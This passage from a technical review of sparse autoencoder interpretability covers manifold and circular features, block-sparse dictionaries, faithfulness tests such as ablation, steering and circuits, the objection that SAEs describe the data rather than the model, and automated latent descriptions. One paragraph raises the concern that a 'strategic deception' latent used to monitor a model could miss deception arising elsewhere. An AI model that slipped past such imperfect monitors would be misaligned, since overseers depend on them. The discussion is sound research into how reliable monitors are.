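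Given only descriptions of a latent's parts (its meta-latents), GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough match in topic would often be enough. A better test replaced each meta-latent with the most similar latent from an ordinary small SAE. After the team retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse, so the parts resemble directions that SAEs also find in the activations themselves.

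The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The other 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein. The network might also place Einstein near "scientist" and "German" because the concepts are related, without using those parts separately. The result is good evidence that many latents share components, but not that the components are the network's real units. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

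### Circles for weekdays and months

Some features may not fit on one direction however finely we divide them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which it is active. A feature with several numbers is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

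- The parts are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The parts are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are independent or never both non-zero. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 are an example. If the first coordinate is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two are not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change that. Both coordinates are also non-zero at nearly every point.

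Real data never meet these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the smallest amount of information that the feature's two parts give about each other under any rotation. The second is the largest fraction of points that lie close to zero along any one direction.

Engels and colleagues looked for candidate irreducible multidimensional features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from three groups placed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few interpretable cases.

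They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The intervention had three steps:

1. Fit a linear map from the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle, with the seven days at equal angles.
2. Move that point to the position of another day.
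3. Set everything else in the activation to its average over all the prompts.

In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The team also moved the point inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 weekday questions right, about what guessing would give, so a circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

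The same intervention also worked with the plane from the group of SAE latents. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored an average of 2.01 higher than the old one, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When the team reused both at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a difference of 2.32, while the directly fitted circle had almost no effect. Together, the latents captured something the model uses, although no single latent represented it.

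As in the earlier circle example, no pair of axes is special, so describing the circle as two linear features, its horizontal and vertical coordinates, is possible but arbitrary. Engels and colleagues still treat activations as sums of features and drop only the requirement that each feature be one-dimensional.

### Curves and surfaces in pieces

A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle, that may bend through several dimensions. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that adding latents kept lowering the loss, because each latent could specialise in a shorter arc. If this tiling, as they call it, also happens in real models, a large SAE might use its latents to divide a common manifold ever more finely instead of learning rare features. In one simulation,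 a single manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

It is unknown whether this happens in practice. When the distance from the centre varied as well as the angle, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents early on. The circles in GPT-2 also vary in both, so the worst case may be uncommon.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. The SAE captures the manifold if one small group of latents reconstructs all of it, and the group is no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. It shatters the manifold if different regions activate almost entirely different latents. In dilution, different regions share some active latents, but no small group reconstructs the whole manifold. Capture is harder because latent activations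 in ordinary SAEs are never negative. Two latents can therefore reconstruct only points in the wedge between their directions, so a circle around the origin, which occupies two dimensions, needs at least three.

The team, mostly from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained five SAE designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They found curves or surfaces for weekdays, colours, temperatures, ages and years. Moving an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly. They then reconstructed each manifold by adding its most useful latents one at a time. The results showed dilution, because the fit kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied.

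Many of the latents that divided up a manifold still made sense individually. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes latents labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" at opposite ends of the temperature manifold. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. Each label can be accurate without indicating that the latent belongs to an ordered scale.

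### Blocks in place of single directions

If features have several dimensions, a dictionary could store small subspaces instead of directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls such a dictionary a block-sparse featurizer. Each block has b directions, and the encoder computes a vector of b numbers for it, which may be negative. Two of the paper's three designs keep the k blocks whose vectors have the largest norm and set the others to zero. The norm shows how strongly a concept is present, and the numbers show where on the manifold the activation lies. Rotating the directions within a block changes neither the choice of blocks nor the reconstruction, so the unit is the subspace rather than any direction in it.

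On artificial data made by summing points from known lines and manifolds, the best-matching block explained 93–97% of the variance of each true feature's contribution, while the best-matching latent of a TopK SAE explained about 53%. This comparison favours blocks, because no single direction can explain more than half the variance of points spread evenly around a circle. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a fairer comparison by also grouping the SAE's latents after training. They used 128 features, half of them curved, with four present in each activation.

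| Method | Variance explained, independent features (%) | Variance explained, correlated features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE latent | 36 | 36 |
| SAE latents grouped after training | 60–65 | 41–59 |
| One block of three dimensions | 77 | 77 |

Grouping recovered much of what the single latents seemed to miss, but it worked less well when features tended to occur together.

Fel and colleagues also asked which method describes activations from the image model DINOv3 in the fewest bits. Some of the bits record which items are active. Picking 10 of 1,000 three-dimensional blocks takes about 78 bits, while picking 30 of 3,000 separate latents takes about 239. With the bits for the values, the errors and the dictionary included, blocks needed fewer bits at every size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions needed the fewest. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, they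 still used only about three on average. But the calculation treats every set of latents as equally likely. Latents on the same manifold occur in predictable groups, and a code that exploited this would narrow the gap.

Researchers had long known that the image model InceptionV1 has separate neurons for curves at different orientations. A single block covered all these orientations. It also contained a component that repeats every 180 degrees, which would explain why some of those neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

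Features can still split across blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some manifolds split between two nearly perpendicular blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Which manifolds split varied with the random seed, although every feature had its own block in at least one of ten runs. A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. Blocks can also be too big. One held three unrelated linear features. They tried to fix this by mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training did not match features to blocks of the right size under any of the four selection rules they tried. On the real image models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were still split among several blocks.

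### How an SAE's form limits what it can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each sparse autoencoder design can detect only concepts of certain shapes, because the design determines where in activation space a latent can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts share a direction and differ only in strength, at 1, 2 and 3. Any such latent that is active at 2 is also active at 1 or 3, so none can detect only the middle concept. A TopK latent is active only when its value is among the k largest, so it is active over a range of angles instead. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every activation, however many dimensions a concept has.

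They confirmed both limits with artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected a cluster perfectly (an F1 of 1) if a flat boundary could separate it from the rest, but otherwise reached an F1 of at most 0.5. With clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. Their own design, SpaDE, activates latents based on the input's distance from learned points. It handled both cases, though it sometimes divided one cluster into several.

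These tests used concepts that never occur together, while SAEs are meant for sums of concepts. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models activations as a collection of regions, each with its own few directions of variation. Fel and colleagues found that this method explained only 38% of the variance in their artificial sums, because it treats each activation as coming from one region. When they added up the contributions of several regions, the figure rose to 88%.

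An SAE's failure to find a circle is therefore weak evidence that the model has none, and a list of single directions is weak evidence that the model's features are one-dimensional. Blocks return subspaces whatever the data, so their output is also weak evidence that features are multidimensional. The finding that DINOv3's blocks used about three of 16 available dimensions is more informative, because the design allowed them to use more or fewer.

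### The case for tiling

Many latents can describe a curve correctly, though not briefly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of its variation took six dimensions. The representation was therefore not a single "character count" direction, even though a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

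The dictionary came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that handles several layers together. Ten of its latents tracked the character count, each over its own range, with one active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Two or three were active at a time, and their relative strengths gave the position in between. Together, they reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Moving the activation within the six-dimensional space to the average position for another count changed where the model broke the line.

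Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. Latents are useful because researchers can find them without knowing what to look for. The team first tried to study the task without latents and made little progress, partly because they were training probes for quantities the model did not represent cleanly. But describing the computation with latents incurs what they call a "complexity tax". Some attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve until it lines up with the other. If each curve had ten latents, describing the same comparison could take up to 100 pairwise interactions.

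This defence works only if the latents cover the curve accurately and someone knows which ones belong together. Finding the groups is still difficult. Bhalla and colleagues tested several grouping methods on nine latents from three known manifolds. Grouping them by the similarity of their decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the manifolds. Methods based on which latents are active together did better, and one of them also found an unfamiliar manifold for degrees of scientific uncertainty.

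### Groups of latents as units

If the right unit is a group of latents, it consists of a subspace and the shape that activations trace in it. Each latent then marks a region of that shape. The label "35 to 55 characters" can correctly describe when a latent is active even if the model has no separate variable for that range. Autoencoders trained with different seeds could then disagree partly because they divide the same shape in different but equally correct ways.

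A single latent can still represent a feature that lies on one line. Nobody knows what share of a language model's features do. Engels and colleagues found only a few clear circles, while the researchers at Goodfire expect curved structures to be widespread.

A group of latents still has to pass the test of indivisibility. The nine latents for coloured shapes form a group, but if colour and shape are independent, a rotation separates the group into a colour part and a shape part. No rotation does this for the weekday circle. However, the test result depends on the text as well as the network. If most squares in the text were blue, colour and shape would no longer be independent, and the test could count them as one feature even if the network computed with each separately.

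## Whether the features are faithful to what the model computes

Even if an SAE describes a structure well, the network may not compute with it, as with GPT-2's circle of weekdays. People who call an SAE faithful can mean that it reconstructs the activation accurately, or that the model's output stays about the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The strongest meaning is that the latents are model variables, the quantities that the network computes and uses.

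### How each grade can hold without the next

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first has a variance of 999. The second is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, with a variance of 1. An SAE that reconstructs the first entry perfectly and always returns 0 for the second explains 99.9% of the variance, but its reconstruction lacks the information the network needs to predict "is" or "are" correctly.

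An SAE can also preserve the model's output without representing the variables the model uses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) gives an example from a well-studied task. GPT-2 Small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research found that the model detects which name is repeated and where, then copies the other name. An SAE could have one latent for every combination of the two names and their order, about 100,000 in all. It would reconstruct almost everything relevant to the task with a single active latent and preserve the model's answer, even though the model handles the names and their order separately.

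An SAE can meet a stricter grade of faithfulness without meeting a weaker one. End-to-end SAEs train on the model's output probabilities rather than only on its activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) note in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that these SAEs generally reconstruct activations badly but change the model's output little.

### How much the output suffers

Something close to the two-entry example happens in real models. At a few tokens, often the first in a text, a few entries of the activation are enormous. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these entries caused 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models to lie along a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The variance outside that direction is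 only about 0.1% of the total, so missing a third of it barely changes the overall figure.

This affects some public SAEs more than others. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the main direction is typically about twice the overall unexplained share, while for the first Gemma Scope the two are almost equal.

To test whether an SAE's reconstruction preserves the model's output, researchers substitute it for the activation at one layer, run the later layers on it, and measure the rise in cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Delisle and Tan did this for nine models, five of which are in the table. In the "bypass" version, they removed the main direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction.

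| Model | Variance missed outside the main direction (%) | Model's own loss | Increase with SAE | Increase with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 2.88 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 2.73 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 2.97 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32 | 2.51 | 0.115 | 0.065 |

A loss increase of 0.08 means the correct token gets about 8% less probability on geometric average, and an increase of 0.238 means about 21% less. The SAEs for Llama and Pythia-6.9B missed similar shares of the variance, but the loss rose almost three times as much for Pythia, so reconstruction error is a poor predictor of the effect on the output. These SAEs had only four times as many latents as the activation has entries, and larger ones might do better.

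Some studies report the share of the loss that an SAE "recovers" compared with removing the activation. This can make a real increase in loss look negligible. If removing the activation raised the loss from 3 to 8, an SAE that raised it to 3.1 would have recovered 98%.

The layer also matters. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derived an upper bound on a model's expected loss from measurements of the model running on SAE reconstructions. The bound is the sum of the loss with the reconstruction, the average gap between that loss and the original model's, a penalty for texts that need latents outside a preselected pool, and margins for sampling error. In Llama-3-8B, the bound was tighter at later layers, where the SAEs reconstructed better and the rest of the network amplified their errors less. This pattern was much weaker in GPT-2 Small. For all three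 models tested, the bound was only shown to be lower than the loss from guessing evenly among all tokens, which for GPT-2's vocabulary is 10.8, far above the model's own loss. The type of activation also matters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for MLP outputs preserve performance better than SAEs for attention outputs.

### What the SAE leaves out

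The part of the activation that an SAE misses, called its error, could consist of features that a larger SAE would find, or of something that no SAE can represent. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the two. If an SAE lacks a latent for some feature, its error contains the feature's write direction multiplied by the feature's strength. That strength is roughly a linear function of the activation, so a linear map from the activation should predict this part of the error. They fitted the best such map for public SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and called the error it could not predict "nonlinear error".

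About half of the error was linearly predictable, although the figure ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The error's size was easier to predict than its direction, and larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. At the middle layers studied, adding latents while holding L0 fixed reduced only the linear part of the error and left the nonlinear part about the same. If this trend continues, a wider dictionary alone will never give a complete reconstruction, though allowing more active latents did reduce the nonlinear part.

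Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The SAE for nonlinear error did slightly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to describe. Both kinds of error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

The nonlinear error may partly come from the SAE rather than the model, because an SAE that activates the wrong latents also makes nonlinear errors. But a slower, more accurate way of choosing latents from the same dictionary hardly changed the nonlinear error, even though it cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5%. However, the SAE's reconstruction could predict half of the nonlinear error, which is unsurprising because the error is defined using the reconstruction. These results therefore do not establish that the model has nonlinear features.

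Gurnee found that SAE errors changed GPT-2's output far more than random errors of the same size. Lee and Heimersheim later traced much of this gap to the kind of random error used. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but uniformly random errors are equally likely to point in any direction. When they instead used the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, the effects were generally similar to those of SAE errors, though this varied by layer.

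### Ablating and steering a latent

To find out whether the model uses a latent, researchers change the latent's value and observe the model's output. In ablation, they encode the activation, set the latent to zero and decode. In steering, they add to the latent's value, often at every token position. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares both with an unedited reconstruction, so that the SAE's error does not count toward the effect. If the loss is 3.00 with the original activation, 3.10 with the unedited reconstruction and 3.12 after an ablation, the latent's effect is 0.02, not 0.12.

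An interchange intervention is more demanding because it tests a hypothesis about what the latent represents. Suppose we think a latent encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. We copy its value from a run on "The teachers" into a run on "The teacher" and check whether the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is". *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) both score candidate units by whether such swaps produce the predicted output. The candidates can be neurons, directions or sets of SAE latents.

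A large ablation effect does not prove that the model itself uses the latent. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the activation (2, 0) as the sum of two latents' contributions, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Ablating the second latent leaves (1, 1), so the later layers receive a signal along the second axis that the original activation did not contain. Delisle and Tan found evidence of this in SAEs that rebuild the dominant direction from many latents. In four models, they removed only the part of each important latent that lay outside the dominant direction. This caused 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent, which suggests that the ablations did harm mainly by leaving other latents' contributions uncancelled. In the five most affected models, about 44–48 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no match in another training run, compared with 19–27 of 50 random latents.

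These latents were also useless for a precise edit. Delisle and Tan copied the values of five latents from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, and counted how often the model switched between "is" and "are". Copying the values of latents from the original top 50 never caused this switch in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When latents aligned with the dominant direction were excluded from the ranking, the success rates were 9%, 32% and 4%.

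### Why influence is not use

Doubling the size of those edits raised the success rates to 49%, 73% and 47%. The latents clearly had influence, but much of it appeared only when the change was twice the difference between the two sentences. Steering often relies on such exaggerated values. If a latent has a cosine of 0.3 with a direction the model uses, adding 10 units of the latent adds 3 units along that direction. The output changes as intended, even if the model has no variable that matches the latent. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes steering with SAE features as too brittle to rely on for debugging.

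Even edits with realistic values can succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing a subspace can have the intended effect on behaviour by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. For example, a network might turn a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and then output twice the second entry plus the third. For every x, the output equals x and comes entirely from the third entry.

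If we replace the component of the x = 1 activation, (1, 0, 1), along (1, 1, 0) with the component from the x = 3 run, the activation becomes (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if x had been 3. But the network never normally uses this direction, since the output ignores the first entry and the second is always zero. Golden Gate Bridge steering therefore shows that a latent's direction can control the model's writing, but showing that the model uses the direction as a unit would also require evidence that normal variation along it drives the normal output.

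### Circuits built from latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) looked for the latents that jointly produce a behaviour in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, such as choosing the right verb form after phrases like "The girl that the teacher sees". They treated the latents of SAEs throughout the network as parts of the model's computation, and included each SAE's error as an extra part to account for what the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

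For each part, they estimated how the model's preference between two verb forms would change if the part took its value from a sentence with the other subject number. Testing every latent separately would have taken too long, so the simplest estimate was

effect ≈ slope of the preference × (new value − old value).

They kept the parts with the largest effects and called this set a circuit, C. They then fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value and computed

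faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average preference for the correct form, M is the whole model and ∅ means that every part is at its average. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything averaged and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75.

About 100 parts explained most of the behaviour in Pythia, and about 500 did in Gemma. With neurons, explaining half of it took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Ablating a few latents destroyed the behaviour, even when all the SAE errors stayed in place. This is much better evidence that the models use these latents than steering a single latent would be, because the edits held latents at their average values instead of pushing them to extremes.

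The comparison with neurons favours the circuits, however, because it counts each SAE error as one part even though the error is a whole vector. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also evaluated only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because many early latents respond to particular words that did not recur in the test sentences. The circuits they interpreted by hand had 86 parts in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, with a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some latents in these circuits detected the subject's number, some detected the end of the intervening clause, and others favoured a verb form. This explanation is plausible but covers only about a fifth of the behaviour. A small circuit could also contain latents that each combine several of the model's variables.

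### Tests against known variables

Makelov and colleagues could check for such combinations because earlier work had identified the repeated name, the other name and their order as the main variables in GPT-2 Small's name task. For each value of each variable, they averaged the activations of all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. Replacing "Mary" with "John" then means subtracting the direction for "Mary" and adding the one for "John". They used the resulting dictionary, which was built with knowledge of the task, as a standard for the SAEs.

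One test replaced the activations in the relevant attention heads with SAE reconstructions, and a second kept only the SAE errors and the average activation. An ordinary ReLU SAE did well on both tests when trained on sentences from the task, but not when trained on general web text. The task-trained SAE's reconstructions therefore held most of the information needed for the task.

Makelov and colleagues next tested whether changing two latents could change one variable and nothing else. They counted an edit as accurate if the model made the same prediction as it did with the activation from a sentence that really had the new value. They also measured how much of the activation each edit removed, since replacing the whole activation would always work. ReLU SAEs did much worse than the standard, while Gated SAEs (which separate choosing latents from setting their values) and especially TopK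 SAEs were competitive with it. An SAE with random, frozen decoder directions also did much worse, so learning the directions helped.

But the setup considerably favored these SAEs, because they were trained only on sentences from the task and the TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents, one for each variable. The edits also worked best when the team could choose any latents, regardless of what they seemed to mean. The general-purpose ReLU SAEs, which are closer to the SAEs people use in practice, did even worse. Delisle and Tan later edited five latents at a time on a version of the same task in eight models, using SAEs trained on Wikipedia text, and most success rates were below 4%. Their latents came from one layer instead of the heads known to matter, so the two results are not directly comparable.

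### Pushing activations along SAE directions

Another test is to push a model's activations in different directions and measure how large a push must be to change the output. This requires no hypothesis about what a latent means. Later layers may need to suppress the interference that superposition creates. They would then also suppress a small random push, because it is spread over many features, but a push along one feature's direction should change the output at a smaller size. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that small random pushes away from real activations barely changed the output, a pattern it calls a plateau. Smaller pushes were enough when they were directed towards other real activations, but Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because those pushes also subtracted the original activation.

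Lee and Heimersheim corrected for this and tested SAE directions at one layer of GPT-2. All of the SAE directions affected the model's output more than uniformly random directions did. Whether they also had more effect than random directions that matched the activations' covariance depended on the SAE's design and L0. The directions of end-to-end SAEs had no stronger effect than those of other SAEs, even though end-to-end SAEs are trained on the model's output.

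Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations by adding latents together. These behaved more like real activations when the latents were combined with realistic statistics and geometry, but they still lacked the plateaus around real activations, where small changes barely affect the model's later layers. Real activations therefore seem to have some structure that a list of active latents does not capture.

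More recent preliminary experiments compared SAE latents with contrastive directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. A contrastive direction is the difference between the average activations for two sets of matched prompts, such as 30 in English and 30 in Mandarin. The researchers pushed activations along each direction at an early layer and measured the change near the end of the network. Much smaller pushes had an effect along contrastive directions for language, programming language and gender than along SAE directions, which mostly behaved like random directions. The result was similar for latents active on the prompt and for latents chosen at random.

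This counts against the idea that the model treats SAE directions as special. But switching from English to Mandarin affects nearly every later word, while many latents concern narrow topics that should matter little in an unrelated sentence. A contrastive direction may also be a sum of many features, in which case its strong effect would not follow from the theory of suppressed interference. A fairer test would compare latents and contrastive directions for equally broad concepts.

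### The objection that SAEs find structure in the data

These mixed results would make sense if SAEs partly describe the text instead of the model. Chughtai and Bushnaq, in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay written at Apollo Research, distinguish "features of the activations" from "features of the model". Their argument has four premises:

1. An ordinary SAE learns only from the activations at one layer, so its loss does not depend on what later layers do with them.
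2. Activations carry over structure from the text, including structure that the model does not use.
3. An SAE's loss rewards any latents that describe the activations accurately and sparsely, whether or not the model uses them.
4. The variables that a model uses depend on how its later layers read the activations.

It follows that an SAE can meet its training goal perfectly and still miss the model's variables.

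The first premise is true by construction. To illustrate the second, Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a model that receives two numbers, x and y, which always lie on a complicated curve. The model treats them as unrelated, but its activations still contain the curve. Heimersheim gives a more realistic case in a post on whether SAEs recover a model's own features. In his example, a language model never saw Wikipedia in training, but an SAE is trained on its activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE might learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, although the model had no reason to learn one.

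*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* supports the third premise by deriving splitting and absorption from the way an L1 penalty and non-negative latents interact with the data. The derivation requires no assumption about the model's true features. A biased dataset could have a similar effect. In an example from *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, profession and gender are strongly correlated in the SAE's training text, so the SAE might merge them in one latent even if the model represents them separately.

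The fourth premise is the hardest to answer. Two networks could be identical up to some layer, where both represent red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, but differ after it. One network then uses colour and shape separately, while the other uses each of the four combinations differently. An SAE trained at that layer gets the same activations from both networks and learns the same latents, so those latents can match the variables used by at most one of them. More data, more latents or perfect agreement between seeds would not help.

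The layer can also contain by-products of a calculation. In another of Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples, ten neurons work together to approximate x², and the next layer uses only one direction in their ten-dimensional space. That direction can't be identified from the activations, so an SAE will probably return several others.

Heimersheim worries that such errors would mislead people who use latents for monitoring. An SAE trained on activations from a model playing strategy games might find a "strategic deception" latent. If the model uses a broader variable for power dynamics, the latent could detect deception well in those games but miss deception that the same variable produces elsewhere.

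### Replies to the objection

One reply is to test each latent by intervening on it, because changing structure that the model does not use should not change its output. This can rule out the unused curve, but it helps less with the coloured shapes, since steering with "red square" would affect the output in both networks.

A second reply is that a good model should represent the structure in its data. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and this training rewards learning any regularity that helps. One commenter on the essay cites the good regulator theorem, roughly that a system that controls something well must contain a model of it. If so, many regularities that an SAE finds in the text should also be present in the network. The unused curve is then a less worrying analogy for language models, especially for common regularities. But the same commenter points out that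 a model needs to keep only the information that improves its performance, and a finite model cannot learn everything. The reply also doesn't address the fourth premise, because a model can contain all the information about colour and shape without dividing it up as the SAE does.

The model's computation may be sparse, as well as the text. A language model can write Latin, complete Rust code and discuss politics, but it rarely does all of these at once, so the variables it uses for one task would usually be inactive during the others. An SAE could then separate the tasks correctly even if it divided the variables within each task incorrectly.

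Other commenters accept that the divisions may differ but do not think this matters much. They argue that it is useful to know that a model represents red squares, even if it stores "red" and "square" separately, and that one can study the later layers to see how it combines them. The essay's side replies that neurons meet the same standard, since they reproduce every activation without error and one could also work out the model's variables from them. SAE latents are usually easier to understand than neurons, which is a good reason to use them, but defending them only as a helpful description gives up the claim that they are the model's own units.

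Chughtai and Bushnaq do not consider their argument conclusive, hence the "may" in their title. They recommend methods that use more information about the computation, such as end-to-end SAEs, crosscoders, transcoders (which learn to predict a layer's output from its input) or direct decomposition of the weights. They doubt that current versions of these methods solve the problem. For example, if a layer only rotates the plane that contains the unused curve, a crosscoder trained on activations from before and after the layer would still divide the curve into latents.

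## Whether the features can be put into words people can use

People might not be able to describe a latent even if it matched one of the model's own variables. A latent is communicable to people if someone who has only its description can predict when it will and won't be active, and how changing its value will change the output. In Saurez and colleagues' theorem, "communicable" means only that later parts of the network can read the feature.

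A label can fit all of a latent's strongest examples and still fail this test. Suppose a latent's ten strongest examples all come from reports of chess matches, but most of its weaker ones come from football reports and election coverage. Someone who knows only the label "chess" would not expect the latent to be active on football or election texts. The latent might also be inactive on half of all chess reports, which a list of texts that activate it would not reveal.

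### How language models write and test descriptions

An SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers usually have language models describe them, a method known as automated interpretation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, did this in three steps:

1. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each latent was active.
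2. For each latent, they showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description.
3. They gave the description to a judge model with new passages and measured how well the judge could predict the latent's behaviour.

The passages chosen in the second step affect the descriptions. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples were concise and specific but often failed on weaker ones. Those based on the full range of strengths covered more cases but were sometimes too vague. The scores in the third step also test different things.

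| Score | What the judge model does | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the latent's strength at every token | Most inactive text, since the test usually uses the strongest examples and a few random ones |
| Detection | Decides whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage | Which token activates it, and how strongly |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent | The wider context, if knowing the token is enough |
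| Intervention | Judges how well the description fits text that the model writes while researchers change the latent | When the latent is normally active |

Simulation is the oldest of these methods and the most expensive. Scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B costs about $590 by detection, but between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 passages. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

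A description can get a high detection score and still be almost useless on ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. Suppose the judge is right about 90% of each, and the latent is active in only one in 10,000 passages of ordinary text. In a million passages, the judge would pick out 90 of the 100 active ones, but also about 100,000 inactive ones.

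Randomly chosen inactive passages also make the test easy. If a latent responds to cold weather and the inactive passages are about tax law, the description "weather" will score as well as "cold weather". Delisle and Tan added passages on which the latent was inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction was active. They also had two different models write descriptions and test each other's, so that no model tested its own. Even a high score on a hard test would not show that the network being studied had learned the latent's concept, because latents from networks with random weights can also score well.

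### Descriptions of what a latent does

Most of these scores are based only on the text that activates a latent, not on its effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about business competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Only the two facts together suggest that it represents war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

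In the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one written while the described latent was amplified and two written while random latents were amplified, and chose the set that matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on activating text and 56.5% of the time with descriptions based on the tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes. The token-based descriptions were worse at predicting which text activates the latent. Giving the describing model both kinds of information improved both the judge's accuracy and the predictions of activating text.
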